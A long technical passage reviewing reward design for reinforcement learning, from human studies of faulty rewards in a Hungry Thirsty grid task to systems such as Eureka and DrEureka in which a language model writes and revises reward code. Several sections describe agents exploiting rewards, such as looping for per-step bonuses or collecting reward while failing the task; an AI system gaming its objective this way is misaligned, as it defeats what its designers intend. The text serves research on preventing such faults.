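Participant P25 submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] and explained the choice while working. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which P25 considered best, and −1 to being both, which P25 considered worst. P25 also thought being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, and gave them 0.3 and −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink until the episode ends, even though each number sounds reasonable.

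Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. The agent leaves the water and happens to reach the food without getting thirsty. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so the agent eats about ten times and then walks back hungry and thirsty. The trip takes about 28 steps.

| Behaviour over 28 steps | Calculation | Reward | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
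| Fetch food and return | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Keep drinking | 28 × 0.3 | 8.4 | 0 |

Drinking earns more than twice as much as this trip. The agent has a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty. Otherwise, it has to turn back without eating.

Replacing the 0.3 with 0 wouldn't fix the reward on its own. Drinking would then earn nothing and a lucky trip would earn about 1 point, but unlucky trips are more common and would lose points, so the agent would still do best by staying at the water. The penalty for being both hungry and thirsty also has to shrink, because the agent can't fetch food without risking it.

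When the food is only three steps away, a lucky trip under P25's original reward earns 7.9 in 16 steps, compared with 4.8 for drinking. Unlucky trips cancel much of this advantage, but the reward still comes much closer to specifying the task than it does when the food is farther away. A designer who tests only layouts with short walks can easily miss this kind of fault.

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and 83% described rating how good each condition was, as P25 did. But the agent adds up these ratings over time, so a mediocre condition it can stay in indefinitely can be worth more than a good one it has to leave. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

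Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. Participant P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But the reward P23 submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for that condition. This reward works when the food and water are in adjacent corners and fails when they are in opposite corners.

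The study covers one toy task and one-hour sessions. All but one of the participants were students, and a university course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify as an expert. An engineer who spends months on one robot would probably catch a policy that never eats. But these participants had only four numbers to set and could see an exact task metric, while the designer of a walking robot may have 17 weights to set and no such metric.

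### Treating the written reward as evidence

If even experts write rewards that fail in some layouts, a robot could treat its reward as a clue to what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for a designer who tests a reward in one environment and then uses the robot in another.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The test area has no lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalize it in the reward function. A robot that follows this reward literally will drive straight across any lava on its route. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the test area, so the designer's choice of reward provides no information about lava.

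The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × R)

Here R is the total intended reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β represents how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. The plausible weights for dirt and grass lie close together, but the weight for lava can be almost anything.

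The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose the plausible weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximizes the average reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot assume the worst plausible weight, here −10, so it walks around the lava.

In simulated grid worlds, this cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took its reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot entered lava that the classifier had mislabelled as the target. The cautious robot had the harder task of inferring weights on the raw readings from behaviour planned on the classifier's output.

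Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The method has to solve many planning problems to work out the probabilities, which is slow in complex environments. It also was not tested with human designers. A program picked the written rewards at random in the simpler experiments, and the researchers set them in the others.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts but not others. But the method assumes that the reward works in training, so it can't correct one that fails there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes the same assumption. If a reward like P25's makes the agent drink forever in the training layout, the method will treat drinking as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out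 systematic mistakes, and rating each condition separately appears to be such a mistake.

### One reward per environment

A designer who tunes a single reward for several environments often fixes one and breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. Their method treats each one as evidence about the same intended reward, multiplies the probabilities from the formula above, and plans with the average of the plausible weights.

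For example, a robot arm may have to keep away from a vase in one room and a person's head in another. The designer can weight the vase against the table in the first room without considering the person, and the method combines the weights chosen for each room.

Ratner and colleagues had 30 people set reward weights for grid worlds and 60 people set them for a simulated arm with seven joints. The arm's reward had four weights, for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and the table. Participants set the weights with sliders, either separately for each environment or as a single set for all of them.

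Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and reduced regret in new environments by 69.8%. Regret is the amount of intended reward the robot loses compared with the best possible path. Participants also rated separate design much easier to use.

In further grid-world tests, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the joint reward was already easy to tune, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as the joint one. The method saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

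This limits its use for the rewards discussed so far. In Hungry Thirsty, all four conditions can occur in every layout, and a walking robot uses torque and has a posture on any terrain, so splitting either task by environment wouldn't reduce the number of weights the designer has to consider at once. Driving may suit the method better, because some roads have no pedestrians and others have no lane changes.

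The studies were also easier than real design work in two ways. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they wanted the robot to take, so they didn't have to decide what good behaviour looked like. A planner computed the robot's path directly from the weights, so participants didn't have to work out whether a failure came from the reward or the learner.

### Scoring a reward before training

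Another way to help is to check a reward before anyone trains on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a few recorded episodes from best to worst, and a program ranks the same episodes by their return under the proposed reward. The coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Without ties, it is

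(pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Their example is a car with a return of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These values rank the three outcomes correctly but, like the driving rewards described earlier, allow too much risk. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 4 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), which ranks it above a parked car, whereas most people would prefer the parked car. The three outcomes and this risky car form six pairs. The returns match people's preferences on five pairs and not on the sixth, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

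In tasks that never end, potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the compared episodes have the same starting conditions, so designers aren't penalized for this harmless shaping.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 episodes and repeatedly chose between two rewards. To reduce the effect of overfitting, the researchers judged the rewards by training three algorithms with many settings.

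| Information given | Chose the better reward | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

With the rewards alone, more than half of the participants did no better than chance. The coefficient may help less in practice. The researchers generated the ranking from the task metric, but on a real project a person has to watch and rank the episodes, which takes time and may introduce mistakes.

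The coefficient also depends on which episodes the person ranks. It would have revealed the problem with P25's reward if the sample had included one agent that drank throughout and another that fetched food from far away, but not if all the episodes came from agents that ate regularly. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting episodes from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that the behaviour varies. A reward can also rank every episode correctly and still be hard to learn from, so a high coefficient doesn't rule out overfitting.

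Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In a second study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see each clip's return under their current weights, but only six also saw the coefficient.

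Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups are tiny. The reported spread among the five people without the coefficient is so wide that one of them must have written a reward that worked almost every time, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. Lunar Lander's default reward succeeded in every test, so the available terms were good enough and the difficulty was in weighting them.

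Participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it saved little work. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had an algorithm choose the weights that best matched 148 of the researcher's comparisons. Agents trained with its rewards landed on the pad in 70% of tests, about as often as agents trained with rewards from participants who had seen the coefficient. The study left out tools that use a language model to write the reward, because most of them train a new agent for every revision, which would keep participants waiting too long.

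## Eureka and other systems in which a language model writes the reward

Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, writes the reward function as code, receives training statistics and revises the code. Automating the revisions saves a person from waiting while the agent retrains after each one, and a program can train many agents at once and continue overnight.

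### Searching for rewards before language models

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness measure its designer uses to judge it. It defined the optimal reward as the one that produces the highest average fitness. In an earlier version of the Hungry Thirsty task, the best of 3,240 rewards tested was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], in the order used above. Under this reward, a hungry agent received 0.04 less if it was also thirsty, although fitness counted only the steps without hunger. Trying every combination becomes impractical with more than a few weights. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) used a program called AutoRL, which trains up to 1,000 agents per task and uses earlier results to choose each new set of weights. For distance travelled by the MuJoCo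 humanoid, AutoRL did 489% better than tuning the learning algorithm's settings. The best reward gave speed a weight of 0.91 and survival only 0.06. But AutoRL could only change the weights of terms that someone had already written.

### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the terms as well as the weights. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Their system, Eureka, needs a simulator, a short description of the task and a task score, which is a formula or test for judging a trained policy. It works in rounds:

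1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe, such as joint angles and object positions. It doesn't receive the benchmark's own reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Eureka trains one policy on each working reward, with the same algorithm and settings, and calculates its task score.
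4. It selects the reward whose policy scored highest.
5. It gives GPT-4 this reward, along with the values of each term, the task score and the episode length at regular points during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, producing 400 candidate rewards in total. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four each. One search took less than a day on a computer with eight graphics processors.

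The instructions to GPT-4 include general advice on reading the statistics. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes during training, it should rescale, rewrite or drop that term, and if a term is much larger than the others, it should shrink it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, without the statistics for each term, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

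In one search, the reward for a running humanoid was exp(speed) + exp(torso height). During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 changed the reward to exp(speed ÷ 5) + exp(height ÷ 10) and added a penalty for effort, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The change flattened both terms, but it flattened the speed term much more. At 5 metres per second, a small gain in height now counted about nine times as much, relative to a small gain in speed, as it had before.

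A revision can raise the score without working as intended. For a robot hand turning an object, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning it faster than 5 radians per second. The penalty is exp(−10 × excess speed), which falls from almost 1 just above the limit to 0.00005 at 6 radians per second, so it barely penalizes fast spinning. The score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka trains each candidate only once during the search, so some of that rise may be luck.

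### Eight rewards for pressing a button

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka on a task from the Meta-World benchmark, in which a simulated arm has to press a button. The researchers used eight candidate reward programs per round instead of 16. All eight ran without errors, and the researchers trained a policy with each one for 1 million steps.

The same model, given the same instructions, wrote eight rewards. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded, so a designer who asks for a single reward may get either result. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model statistics on the reward's terms, which included terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. The model then revised this reward for the next round.

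A success rate of 0% doesn't show whether the worst reward favoured the wrong behaviour or the learner didn't reach the right one. Scoring both the best and the worst policy with that reward could show which happened, without further training. Eureka discards the reward, which is enough to select the highest-scoring one but may eliminate a reward that would have worked with more exploration.

CARD, a system that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, makes a similar check before training. It stores successful and failed episodes from earlier rounds and rejects any new reward that doesn't score the successes above the failures.

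### Comparison with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came with NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator and covered machines from a balancing pole to a humanoid. The other 20 required two robot hands to work together, for example to pass an object or open a bottle. They compared Eureka's rewards with those that the researchers who designed the tasks had written and supplied with the benchmarks.

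Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's summary describes this as outperforming human experts on 83% of the tasks, but the figure appears to include ties.

The task scores have different units, so Ma and colleagues converted those for the Isaac Gym tasks with

normalized score = (Eureka − direct) ÷ |human − direct|

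where "direct" is the result of training on the task score itself. A value of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human-written reward. Across all 29 tasks, the average improvement was 52%, after Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. The limit matters because the normalized score becomes very large when the human-written reward is barely better than direct training. A reward for opening a cabinet drawer scored 11.98.

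The drawer reward is the sum of three terms. Two are for gripping the handle and are worth at most 1 each, and the third equals exp(20 × opening in metres). An arm that holds the handle of a closed drawer earns at most 3 per step. At 0.39 metres, where the task counts as solved, the third term is worth about 2,440. This avoids the problem of the robot arm that held its brick, because holding the handle earns almost nothing compared with opening the drawer. All three terms have a weight of 1, so the 20 inside the exponential determines how much opening the drawer counts relative to gripping the handle.

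The benchmarks' designers had tuned the learning settings to suit the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But the comparison favoured Eureka in other ways. The reported results come from the best of five searches, and each search selected rewards by the same score that Ma and colleagues then used for the comparison. The human-written rewards may also have had other aims. On the MuJoCo humanoid, for example, Eureka's reward led to a speed of 7.68 and the standard reward to 5.92, but the standard reward also includes a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for effort, and the comparison measured only speed.

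The results therefore show that a language model and hundreds of training runs can find rewards that do better on a given score, but not how well an engineer would do with as many runs or whether the behaviour is better in ways the score leaves out. In a small test, a person guided Eureka's revisions of the reward for a running humanoid by writing comments instead of using a score. Ma and colleagues showed 20 people videos of this humanoid and of one from the ordinary score-guided search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran slightly slower but had a steadier gait.

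Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. On a kettle-pouring task, this raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. That fits the Lunar Lander study, in which participants had all the terms they needed but often chose bad weights.

### Human comments and preferences

For tasks with no formula for success, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets a person guide the revisions to the reward. After each training run, the person watches a video of the robot and describes what should change, without seeing the code. For example, a four-legged robot trained to lie down lay the wrong way up, and one comment about which way its body should face corrected this.

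GPT-4 also receives a simplified description of the simulator and, in one version, an expert's reward for a similar task. Without comments, its rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Stacking a cube was harder, but in the version with an example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Without an example, the first rewards were worse and comments helped less. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so less experienced users might not get the same improvement.

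*REvolve* (2024) has people compare pairs of videos and rates each policy from its wins and losses, as chess players are rated. Rewards whose policies rate higher are more likely to become the basis for new ones. GPT-4 writes each new reward by changing one existing reward or combining two, and it also receives people's written comments. Unlike Eureka, which keeps only the winner of each round, REvolve keeps several separate groups of rewards, so a good idea in a lower-rated reward can survive.

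*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later compared six published systems and found that REvolve did best on three of four sets of tasks. However, the comparison used the benchmarks' scores in place of human preferences, so it tested the search and not the human judgments.

### Asking for safe behaviour on a real robot

A reward can score well in simulation and still be useless on a real machine. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that selects for the score therefore tends to drop penalties for these behaviors.

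DrEureka adds a safety instruction to GPT-4's prompt, calling for reward terms that encourage smooth and stable movement. The search should then choose only among candidate reward functions that contain such terms. GPT-4 also sets the ranges for domain randomization, which varies quantities such as friction and the robot's mass during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and reality.

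Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which was supposed to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| With safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| With safety instruction | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| With safety instruction | GPT-4, average of 16 settings | 1.66 |
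| With safety instruction | GPT-4, best of 16 settings | 1.83 |
| Human-written | Human-designed | 1.32 |

The robot couldn't walk without the safety instruction, but reached 1.21 metres per second with it, even without randomization. This is good evidence that the instruction led to a more usable reward, although it comes from only one robot and task.

DrEureka's best policy was much faster than the human-designed one, but most of the difference seems to come from the randomization rather than the reward. With the human-designed randomization, the two rewards produced speeds of 1.35 and 1.32, a difference well within the variation between tests. The human-written reward also had to train the robot for a range of speeds, while GPT-4's was for this task only.

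Ma and colleagues also used DrEureka to train the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no one had designed a reward. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds.

### Structure, weights and tree search

A reward can fail because it lacks a necessary term or because its terms have the wrong weights. When a language model rewrites the whole reward program at once, a good set of terms may perform badly only because the model chose the wrong weights. Two later systems address missing terms and wrong weights separately.

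R*, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, first changes the structure of its reward functions. In each round, it makes a quarter of the new rewards by copying a term from one stored reward into another, without using the language model. The language model then writes small programs that compare short stretches of recorded behaviour, and R* fits each reward's parameters to those comparisons.

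Suppose a reward for pressing a button has a reaching term and a pressing term. One recording has totals of 14 for reaching and 0 for pressing, and another has 10 and 2. With equal weights, the first recording scores higher, 14 to 12. If the comparison program ranks the second higher because the arm presses the button, the weight on pressing must be more than twice the weight on reaching for the reward to match that ranking. R* can adjust the weights this way without training a new policy. The comparisons depend on the language model's criteria for progress, but R* still uses the task score to choose among rewards.

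*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every reward in a tree, where each branch records a series of revisions. The language model has separate instructions for changing a reward's structure, changing its weights, borrowing terms from successful rewards, drawing lessons from earlier revisions on the same branch, and trying something different from the rest of the tree.

To decide which reward to revise next, RF-Agent balances past results against the value of trying something new. Apart from a bonus for rewards that the language model itself considers promising, the rule is

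priority = value + λ × √(2·ln(N + 1) ÷ n)

where the value reflects the task scores on that branch, n is how often the search has visited it and N is how often it has visited the parent. Suppose the search has visited the parent nine times. One branch has a value of 0.8 after eight visits, and another has 0.4 after one. At λ = 0.5, their priorities are 1.18 and 1.47, so the search explores the second branch. RF-Agent lowers λ as the search goes on. At λ = 0.1, the priorities are 0.88 and 0.61, so the search returns to the branch that has done better.

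Gao and colleagues report that RF-Agent outperformed earlier systems on 17 simulated tasks. In the later comparison that included REvolve, RF-Agent had the highest average score on two of the 20 tasks where the systems differed.

### Letting a vision model judge the behaviour

Statistics on the reward terms can look the same for a robot that pushes a package gently and one that throws it. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Their system, RDA, first splits the instruction into subtasks. After training, the model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 based on recordings of the robot and generates an explanation of what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

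In one task, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands, but it leaned on the package with its body instead. The package reached the target, so the robot succeeded at the task without following the instruction. RDA revised the reward by multiplying the term for moving the package by the contact value of whichever hand touched it less, so moving the package earned nothing unless both hands were touching it. A penalty for using only one hand would have been weaker, because the robot could have offset it by pushing faster.

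Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on four humanoid tasks. Another vision-language model rated how well the trained robots followed their instructions, and RDA averaged 0.70 to Eureka's 0.47. RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly lower than Eureka's. The model that guided RDA's search and the one that rated the results both came from OpenAI, so they may have missed some of the same errors. Human ratings would be stronger evidence.

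Michel Ma and colleagues took a related approach in 2025 to design rewards for a driver in the racing game Gran Turismo, without using a task score in the search. A vision-language model describes pairs of video clips, and a language model uses the descriptions to choose the better driver. The system ranks the rewards by these choices, and a person then comments on the top-ranked one. To save training time, the system tests only the new rewards that agree best with earlier choices.

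*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried this method on ten robot-arm tasks, with a language model in place of the person. It measured the distance between the resulting rewards and the benchmark's own, where 0 means that both favour the same policies. The average distance was about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the method recovered much of what the benchmark's reward measures. However, in these runs the researchers used the benchmark's scores to decide when to stop training each policy.

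### What the designer still has to supply

These systems do much of the work of choosing reward terms and adjusting their weights, but each needs a way to distinguish good results from bad ones.

| System | What selects the best reward | What else guides the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Task score | Statistics on each term |
| DrEureka | Task score in simulation | Safety instruction and statistics |
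| Text2Reward | Nothing, as it revises one reward at a time | A person's comments |
| REvolve | Human preferences | People's comments |
| R* | Task score | Statistics and comparisons by generated programs |
| RF-Agent | Task score | Statistics and the history of revisions |
| RDA | A vision model's ratings | The vision model's explanations |
| Gran Turismo | A language model's comparisons | A person's comments and statistics |

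*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* observes that most rewards written by language models are still weighted sums and that later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients. The researchers think this is probably why extra rounds bring smaller and smaller gains.

The task score can also contain hand-chosen weights. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, Eureka's score is minus the sum of the errors in walking speed and turning speed, so an error of 0.1 metres per second counts as much as one of 0.1 radians per second, though the task doesn't require that ratio. Anything missing from the score, such as energy use, has a weight of zero unless someone asks for it separately, as DrEureka does with its safety instruction.

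In another of Eureka's tasks, two robot hands must push two blocks to their targets. The published formula gives a score of 1 when both blocks arrive, 0.5 when only the left one does, and 0 when only the right one does. A search that follows this formula will rank a reward that teaches the robot to deliver only the left block above one that teaches it to deliver only the right.

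## Tests of automated reward design: high scores and unwanted behaviour

Systems that write rewards with a language model were each tested on different tasks, with different models and amounts of training, so the published results don't show which system works best or why. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh released in October 2026, rebuilds 14 methods in one framework called BIRD. The framework represents each method as a list of settings, and methods that share a setting run the same code for it, so differences in implementation affect the comparison less.

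### Six systems under the same conditions

The researchers compared Eureka, RDA, REvolve, RF-Agent, R* and CARD on four sets of simulated tasks. Meta-World has a robot arm that opens drawers and pushes objects, and MuJoCo has simple bodies such as the hopper. In Assistax, a robot arm helps a patient, for example by scratching an itch. HumanoidBench has a humanoid that walks and crawls. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search except CARD's ran for five rounds of eight candidates and trained 40 policies. CARD tried one reward at a time and trained only four policies.

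REvolve did best on three of the four sets, and none of the other systems consistently beat another. CARD did worse than the rest, though by less than might be expected with a tenth of the training.

Later rounds added little, which the researchers attributed to the language model mostly adjusting coefficients. As further evidence, they measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own, ignoring any potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of four systems and ten Meta-World tasks, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. This only weakly supports their explanation, because a reward program can change a lot and stay equally far from the benchmark's. The distance also didn't predict how well the trained policies performed, so the searches found effective rewards that differed from those the benchmark's designers had written.

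Feedback between rounds still helped on some of the harder tasks. With a total of 16 candidate reward functions, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten Meta-World tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or one at a time. Writing them all at once did worst on the other three tasks, which were opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object.

### Thirty design choices

The researchers then tested 30 design choices in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly improved the results across nine tasks:

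- testing each policy as it was when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end of training
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking the rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation

With 30 tests, one choice could easily look helpful by chance. The 26 choices that showed no clear benefit include general advice on writing rewards and statistics on each reward term. Those statistics had helped Eureka in its original tests, but those tests used GPT-4 and different tasks, and a newer model may need less help.

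A few simple choices made a difference when combined. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and kept the best, ERA-U, which ranks rewards by Claude's ratings of video frames. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks rewards by the benchmark's measure. In head-to-head comparisons over 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the researchers excluded the development tasks.

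### Rewards that fail in training

A search can discard a reward that visibly fails, so it helps to know how and how often model-written rewards fail. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied this mainly in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. In its DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

One common fault was a bonus that the agent could collect at every step, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward. MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, so 50 steps forward earned at least as much. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Another reward function gave 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key, similar to the grasping reward for the arm that held its brick.

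The other common fault was that the language model misread the interface. For example, it treated the numbers for turning left and moving forward as compass directions, or used variables that the documentation didn't mention. When Wang and colleagues described the interface completely, every reward they trained on passed an automatic check for such errors. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. This case is hard to distinguish from one where the agent hasn't found the goal yet.

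Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted failures on 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. Of the rewards that Eureka generated, 21.2% gave no useful learning signal, and 10.4% let the policy earn a high reward while failing the task. For URDP, a related system that tunes the weights separately, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. In one case, a policy that was supposed to open a pair of scissors held them slightly open and collected reward at every step. In another, the language model rewarded a pot's upward speed, which seems relevant to lifting it, but training collapsed.

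At Eureka's rates, a designer who asks for a single reward function gets a bad one almost a third of the time. A search that trains with 16 candidates will usually include several good ones, although failures probably cluster on the hard tasks. The search can identify the good ones only if its score distinguishes success from failure.

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the bad terms in advance. They trained policies on 14 of the tasks with many different weights and used the results to estimate which terms affected success. They gave these estimates to the language model as a graph of causes and effects, and it wrote rewards for the other six tasks without revising them. The trained policies had an average success rate of 85%. When the language model instead generated the graph from the task description, the rate was 9%, so the benefit came from the earlier training runs rather than from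 prompting the model to reason about causes. The method still requires trial and error, but most of it happens once for a whole family of tasks.

The rewards were also tested on recordings of a real robot that a person controlled remotely, with 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks. Rewards written with the graph scored the success above the failure in 96.5% of pairs. Rewards written without it did so in 53.9% of pairs, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

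### Diagnosing a faulty reward

Wang and colleagues argue that reward design with a language model is more like debugging than writing. Their method trains a policy for 500 episodes and checks the results against a few rules. For example, if the average reward is high but the success rate is low, it flags to the language model that the agent may be exploiting the reward. The language model revises the reward up to three times before the full training of 3,000 episodes.

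The table shows success rates with rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find its way along a corridor with locked rooms.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Model-written, first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised with training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with results and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
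| Revised with results, list and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Hand-written | 100% | 29.2% |

Extra training doesn't explain the rise from 2.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey, because agents trained without shaping for the same total number of episodes reached only 4.7%. The diagnosis may not explain it either. The fixed list of faults, which is the same for every reward, accounts for much of the gain over revising with results alone, and the further gain from the diagnosis isn't statistically significant on either task.

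A stricter test weakens the claim further. Wang and colleagues gave the language model the list of common faults and a full description of the interface before its first attempt. Haiku's first rewards then reached 79.2% on DoorKey, and revision raised this to 94.6%. On KeyCorridor, revision lowered the result from 52.1% to 46.5%. Across Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, none of the six differences between first and revised rewards was significant after correction for multiple tests. A simple search with the same number of model calls and training episodes did at least as well as revision. The search briefly tested two rewards, then two revisions of the better one, and trained fully on the best. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit by warning the model about common faults from the start and trying several rewards.

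The diagnosis failed on MuJoCo's walking tasks, which have no test of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero alongside an average return of around 2,000, so the rule for detecting exploited rewards raised a false alarm every time. The language model responded by removing useful terms. On the hopper, the revised rewards led to a return of 525, compared with 882 for the standard reward with the same total number of training episodes. Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is rising. This ended the false alarms, but the results remained poor. The hopper, which mainly needed more training, reached a return of only 472.

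### Comparing rewards too early

A reward can also look bad because it is judged too early in the policy's training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this by copying a partly trained policy, training each copy briefly on a different reward and comparing the results. On a cabinet-opening task for a robot arm, comparisons early in training gave no reliable winner. Later in training, when the copies were also trained for longer, the same reward won every time.

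In the comparisons, a reward with plenty of partial credit tended to do better early in training, while a reward closer to the actual task did better once the arm had some skill. A search that starts every policy from scratch may therefore discard a reward that would have been useful later. Some of the rewards that Yang and colleagues counted as giving no learning signal may also have been useful later in training.

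Wu and colleagues then trained with the partial-credit reward for a short warm-up before switching to the task reward. Over eight runs, this raised the average success score at the end of training from 0.022 to 0.163. The best score during training rose from 0.215 to 0.389, but the runs varied so much that this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.305). Training on the task reward for longer, to match the compute used for the comparisons, raised the best score to 0.339 but left the final score at 0.019.

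The same switch helped much more with one set of model-written rewards than with another, so no single time to switch is right in general. Methods that kept changing the reward in response to recent results did worse than never switching.

### A walking reward that multiplies its terms

Better comparisons don't help when the unwanted behaviour scores well. HumanoidBench's walking task is a useful case because its reward isn't a weighted sum. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, define the reward per step as

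r = height × upright × effort × speed

Each factor is at most 1, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

| Factor | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| Height | The head is at least 1.65 metres above the ground |
| Upright | The torso is within about 26° of vertical |
| Effort | The motors do no work (it never falls below 0.8) |
| Speed | The robot moves forward at 1 metre per second or faster |

Multiplying the terms prevents a robot from offsetting a failure in one with a better result in another. In a weighted sum, a robot could collect the height and posture rewards by standing still. Here, a low score for speed reduces the whole reward, and so does lying down, however fast the robot slides.

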